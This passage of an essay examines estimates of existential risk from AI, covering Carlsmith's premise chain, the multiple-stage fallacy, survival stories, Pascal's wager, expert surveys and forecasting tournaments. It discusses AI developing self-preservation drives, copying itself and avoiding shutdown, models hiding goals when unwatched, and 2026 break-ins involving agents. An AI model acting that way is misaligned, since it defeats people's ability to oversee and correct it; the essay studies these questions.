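| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The many-steps objection is right that uncertainty accumulates. Carlsmith gave every premise at least 40%, and the total still came to about 5%. But 5% is high for a catastrophe of this kind, and in May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%. He didn't specify in his note which premises had changed, but raising the two 40% estimates to 60% would give 11.6%.

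That sensitivity supports the charge of guesswork. When Carlsmith tried his lowest and highest plausible figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and offers them mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" would be even less informative.

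Multiplying the probabilities of any number of steps is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination stage by stage. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed at the time, when he should have imagined what he would believe if Trump had already won the earlier ones.

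The same mistake can make AI look safer than it is. Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of a philosophy blogger, reached a 2.6% chance of catastrophe by multiplying five figures:

90% (someone builds superintelligent agents) × 30% (ordinary training fails to align them) × 30% (better methods fail too) × 40% (nobody shuts them down after a near miss) × 80% (they are able to defeat us) = 2.6%

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the blogger had not thought hard enough about what the earlier failures would imply. If ordinary training has failed, for instance, the problem is probably harder than researchers hoped, so better methods are more likely to fail too. If this raised the third figure from 30% to 60% and the fourth from 40% to 60%, the total would triple to 7.8%, even with the first two figures unchanged.

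A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that arises in ways his premises don't cover. Bentham's Bulldog separately gave misuse of AI an 8% probability, about three times that of the chain above.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if you list enough ways for something to happen and give each a moderate probability, the total becomes very large. In Harms's example, someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, and applies that figure to each of the next hundred years without a reason specific to each year, ends up with a 63% chance of doom.

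The table shows how much the estimated probability of doom depends on how someone divides the question into steps. Every step gets a noncommittal 50% probability, conditional on the earlier outcomes.

| Number of steps | Doom, if every step must go wrong | Doom, if any one going wrong is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Someone with no firm view on any of the questions can therefore get almost any overall probability by choosing how many questions to ask. One safeguard is to divide the problem differently and check whether the result is similar. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives about 4.6%. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, and he doubted that this did much to remove the bias.

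### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They think it is too easy to dismiss any story of destruction as speculative, so they ask optimists to say how humanity will survive. They find four main possibilities:

1. Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
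4. Some systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each possibility is like a slice of Swiss cheese, and disaster has to pass through the holes in all four. If each possibility has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of doom is about 66%. Cappelen and his co-authors also work out what people with more specific hopes would have to conclude.

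| Outlook | Barriers hold | Ban works | Goals are benign | Detection works | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Hopes mainly for benign goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

This partly answers Véliz, because a wide spread in estimates of doom doesn't prove that everyone is clueless. Experts could know something useful about every question and still end up far apart, since their differences over each question multiply. The moderate optimist and the pessimist disagree by less than a factor of two about how likely each safeguard is to fail, but by a factor of ten about doom.

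Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5% or so. They list ways humanity could survive rather than steps to disaster, but they still multiply probabilities, so their answer also depends on the length of the list. They acknowledge that there might be other survival stories. Bentham's Bulldog includes one in which a hostile AI tries to defeat humanity and fails, and gives it a 20% chance. Adding it would cut the moderate optimist's estimate of the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 5%.

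The fourth figure is the chance that detection works if scientists have built extremely powerful AI, nobody has banned it, and its goals are dangerous. Someone who is 90% confident that monitoring works on today's models can't assume the same figure applies under those conditions.

### Pascal's Wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because a mistaken believer loses a few pleasures while a mistaken unbeliever loses eternity. The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow was reminded of this argument in April 2026, when he shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio. Bengio kept insisting that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow asks in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), "how do you know when you've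 lost?" He writes that the AI industry has spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to summon its god, and that if the god fails to appear, someone will always want to spend more.

That is a good question for the people paying for the data centres, but Bengio was asking for precautions against such a machine, not for more money to build one. The equivalent question for him is what evidence could persuade him that the danger had passed, and people who warn about AI ought to have an answer to it.

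Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a well-known flaw in Pascal's reasoning. Many religions promise eternal bliss, so the wager gives no reason to join one rather than another. Arguments from tiny chances of enormous outcomes have the same problem when applied to AI. There is a tiny chance that a machine will kill everyone, and a tiny chance that only a machine could save us from a plague. If any chance is enough, we have an overwhelming reason both to build AI and not to build it.

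A chance of several per cent is large enough to take seriously without making Pascal's mistake. Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic, still believes you are much more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

However, this reply assumes that the figure is several per cent, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has shown. They also point out how much depends on it. A 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 830,000. Either would justify some precautions, but a measure that caused several million deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, could be worth it at 1% and not at 0.01%. The case for precautions doesn't require counting everyone who might ever be born, but Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal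 is most persuasive against people who do, because the loss then becomes so large that almost no probability is small enough to ignore.

Precautions with little downside don't require an exact probability either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Doctorow proposes something similar to Bengio, who wants AI developed as an open and auditable "digital public good". Doctorow wants such public goods now, to protect people from large corporations, and promises to help fight a hostile superintelligence later if one appears.

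### What a P(doom) figure can tell a reader

A single number can show roughly how worried someone is, but people often attach similar numbers to quite different events.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | Above 10% |
| Carlsmith, revised | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | By 2070 | Above 10% |
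| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | Any time | 2.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction, or loss of the ability to make meaningful choices | A few thousand years | At least 5% |

Hubinger and Carlsmith give similar figures for different periods. A 10% risk spread evenly over each period would be about 1% a year for Hubinger and about 0.2% for Carlsmith. Hubinger's figure also covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. A reader also can't tell from the number alone whether it is someone's own judgement or a compromise with other people's. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he would say 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of others.

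Even a well-defined figure isn't enough to decide what to do. Suppose Ana is certain a superintelligence would kill everyone but 95% confident governments will ban it. Ben is certain somebody will build one but 95% confident it will be harmless. Both have a P(doom) of 5%. Ana should put all her effort into the ban, while Ben has no reason to support one unless it would reduce his remaining 5%. Harms dislikes such overall figures for this reason. He says "we might stop" is a poor reason to feel safe, because stopping takes work that people may not do if they feel safe.

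Readers also interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They think experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and politicians then turn those numbers back into vague fears. A breakdown like Carlsmith's is more useful than its total, since a reader who disagrees with one premise can change its probability and see how the total changes.

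A breakdown also shows what a sceptic has to believe to keep the risk below 1%. One way is to give each of the four survival stories about a 68% chance of working, including the last, which matters only if the other three fail. Another is to accept most of Carlsmith's original estimates but firmly reject one premise. Cutting the chance that people can build such AI by 2070 from 65% to below 13% is hard to defend after the progress of 2026. Cutting the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones from 40% to below 8% is more promising, but it requires strong evidence that training works. Someone who is 80% sure that scientific or political barriers will prevent extremely powerful AI still has to be 95% sure that benign goals or monitoring would protect us if it were built.

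None of this is absurd, and it is much easier to believe over five years than over fifty. Near-certainty of doom requires more, because reaching Yudkowsky's 95% would mean giving each of the four stories an almost 99% chance of failing.

A sceptic must also allow for being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's advice to include the chance of error in an assessment in the final probability, which applies to reassuring arguments as much as to alarming ones. Suppose you are 95% sure that an argument for zero risk is sound, and would put the risk at 20% if it weren't. Your P(doom) is then 5% of 20%, or 1%.

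## What studies show about why people disagree

LeCun's P(doom) is very low and Yudkowsky's is very high, and calling such figures guesswork doesn't explain the difference. Researchers have looked for the reasons by surveying AI experts, having opponents work on the question together, and analyzing recorded arguments.

### What AI researchers say they worry about

Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions, mostly because their questions differ. For the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher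 because a minority gave very large figures.

A newer and larger survey seems to point the other way. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats did not feature prominently in the answers, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But this open question recorded the worries that came to mind first, without measuring how likely researchers thought extinction was. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

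Other surveys count much smaller harms as disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They thought that 18 of the 24 had a better than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A financial loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

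In the most recent poll, from October 2026, Cybernews surveyed only 103 researchers, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Worry about catastrophe is evidently common among researchers, though it is seldom their main concern, but none of these results explains why some worry so much more than others.

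### Tool or agent?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Opinions tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

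Despite these correlations, the experts didn't divide neatly into two camps. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a serious risk can still be exaggerated.

Field's survey also suggests that safety researchers and academics disagree more about whether we could control a badly behaved AI than about whether AI will develop a drive for self-preservation. The statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that self-preservation drives will emerge averaged 3.71 among safety researchers and 3.35 among academics. But judging by the published averages, only seven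 safety researchers rated these statements, and most of the safety researchers surveyed came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

In Field's survey, the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. The survey asked how well respondents knew terms such as "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and roughly another 16% knew a little about it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

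Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. If so, reading about the danger should change their minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story about AI. He found no significant effect on opinions. The test was weak because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and nobody read for more than a few minutes.

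The causation could also run the other way. An engineer who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about how it might seek power, or people who already find the danger plausible may be the ones who choose to study it. Most people who study astrology closely believe in it, but that is no evidence for astrology. This kind of self-selection can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a public Harvard event about existential risk from AI answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers surveyed.

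### Eight weeks of argument

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to get sceptics who know little about the arguments to study them for weeks, then see whether they change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues came fairly close in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly over short periods. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

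Sceptics and worried experts read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried expert 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's change was partly due to events outside the debate. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

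So ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason for these sceptics' doubts. It may still explain the views of some engineers in Field's survey, who had never spent 80 hours on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

Each side also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But even learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert. AI's near-term effects on the economy and many of the publicly debated measures of its abilities made poor cruxes.

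The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse. They differed mainly over timing. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

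Many of these sceptics therefore accepted much of the risk argument but expected events to take centuries. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The study's definition of catastrophe also lowered their estimates. It covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so permanent disempowerment alone would not have counted.

The groups' different dates reflected different ways of thinking. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried experts were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world first. People in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own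 peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would mean that surprising new information had emerged, though loyalty to a group could produce the same answer.

### Whose forecasts have been better?

If one side had a much better forecasting record, that would be a reason to trust it. The Forecasting Research Institute had also run a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

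By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI, but the superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group, had expected much slower progress and did worse than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

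But across all the questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that extended current trends. People with better records also did not hold noticeably different views about existential risk. The four AI measures are not fully independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove at least three of them. So the results are a good reason to distrust superforecasters' intuition that AI will change slowly, but they are little help in judging the later steps of the risk argument, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

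Superforecasters have since changed their minds about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The superforecasters' median forecast for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both groups thought it 80% likely to arrive by 2100. But the definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, and the panel was not the group that had given the date of 2450, so these forecasts don't show whether sceptics still expect people to stay in charge for centuries after AGI arrives.

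Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the same panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel pointed out that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so large could happen.

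### Taking the arguments apart

Panels answer the questions that researchers put to them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, wanted to know where people's own arguments part, so they analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The podcast's interviews often last two or three hours, which gives guests time to explain their reasons. Language models did most of the work:

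1. They summarised each guest's views on what AI will do to people and society, and picked out the conclusions and the premises supporting them, including premises the guest had left unspoken.
2. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition.
3. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other guests, and looked for claims that contradicted each other.
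4. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were settled.

Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Their underlying disagreement was over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one.

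The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The table compares the kinds of claim the two sides disagreed on with the kinds they made. If people had been equally likely to dispute every kind, the two columns would match.

| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
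| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Disputes about current facts were only half as common as expected. Both sides mostly accept the same description of today's AI and disagree about what it will lead to. More facts about current systems may therefore resolve less of the disagreement than people hope, unless those facts bear on how such systems develop.

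Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and whose behaviour they can foresee and control. Six of their arguments were that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful because it was designed and did not evolve. Pessimists think that AI's abilities and goals emerge in ways nobody planned. Their most common argument, made by 12 different guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for humans. The contrast between design and emergence is close to Field's contrast between a tool and an agent. Because the two studies used such different methods, they are better evidence together than either is alone.

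The findings have clear limits. One host chose all the guests, and some of the interviews are eight years old, so they concern much weaker AI systems than today's. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only whether the models had reported the arguments faithfully, not whether they had classified the disagreements correctly, which is harder. For instance, "Safety measures will keep pace" is a forecast, but anyone who says it also has cause and effect in mind. People may also hold a view for reasons they wouldn't give in an interview.

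### The questions that divide the two sides

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society will respond, and whether killing everyone will remain difficult. The other studies broadly fit this list. The dispute over design versus emergence is mainly about AI's goals, and whether an off switch would work, which divided Field's respondents, depends on how people respond.

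A fair-minded person has to be willing to move in either direction. Suppose a sceptic's estimate of the risk is 1%, and she sees a 20% chance that some dangerous ability will appear by 2030. If its appearance would raise her estimate to 3.37%, its absence should lower it to 0.41%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely they are, have to average out at the present one:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

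Someone who would worry more if the ability appeared, but no less if it didn't, isn't treating it as a test. For each of the four questions, one can name results that should count for each side.

| Question | Should raise the estimate of risk | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI far surpass people? | Progress keeps accelerating when AI does nearly all the research on a fixed supply of computers | Progress slows even though AI does nearly all the research |
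| Will training produce dangerous goals? | More capable models secretly pursue aims of their own from one task to the next | Several generations of more capable models behave well in unfamiliar situations, even when they believe nobody is watching |
| Will people respond in time? | Leading companies carry on after a serious accident that they know their models caused | Governments or companies stop a profitable model because it is unsafe, and inspectors confirm that rivals have stopped too |
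| Will it stay hard to kill everyone or take permanent control? | Robots keep power stations and chip factories running for long periods without people | Machines still depend on human workers, and defences contain engineered diseases in realistic trials |

Good behaviour is the hardest of these results to interpret, because a model could be hiding its goals. It would be more reassuring if researchers also understood the models' inner workings well enough to look for hidden goals. Bad behaviour also needs careful interpretation. The break-ins of 2026 are the closest events so far to the real-world demonstrations that the sceptics wanted in 2023, and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that one of them involved 700 OpenAI agents. But those agents were trying to solve a problem they had been given, which is very different from copying themselves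 and resisting shutdown for their own purposes.

The same result won't necessarily move both sides. In the 2023 study, the worried experts' best cruxes mostly concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI would seek power. Someone who doubts that any machine could kill all eight billion people would learn little from a better training method, and a successful trial of disease defences wouldn't sway someone who thinks a hostile superintelligence would find a way regardless.
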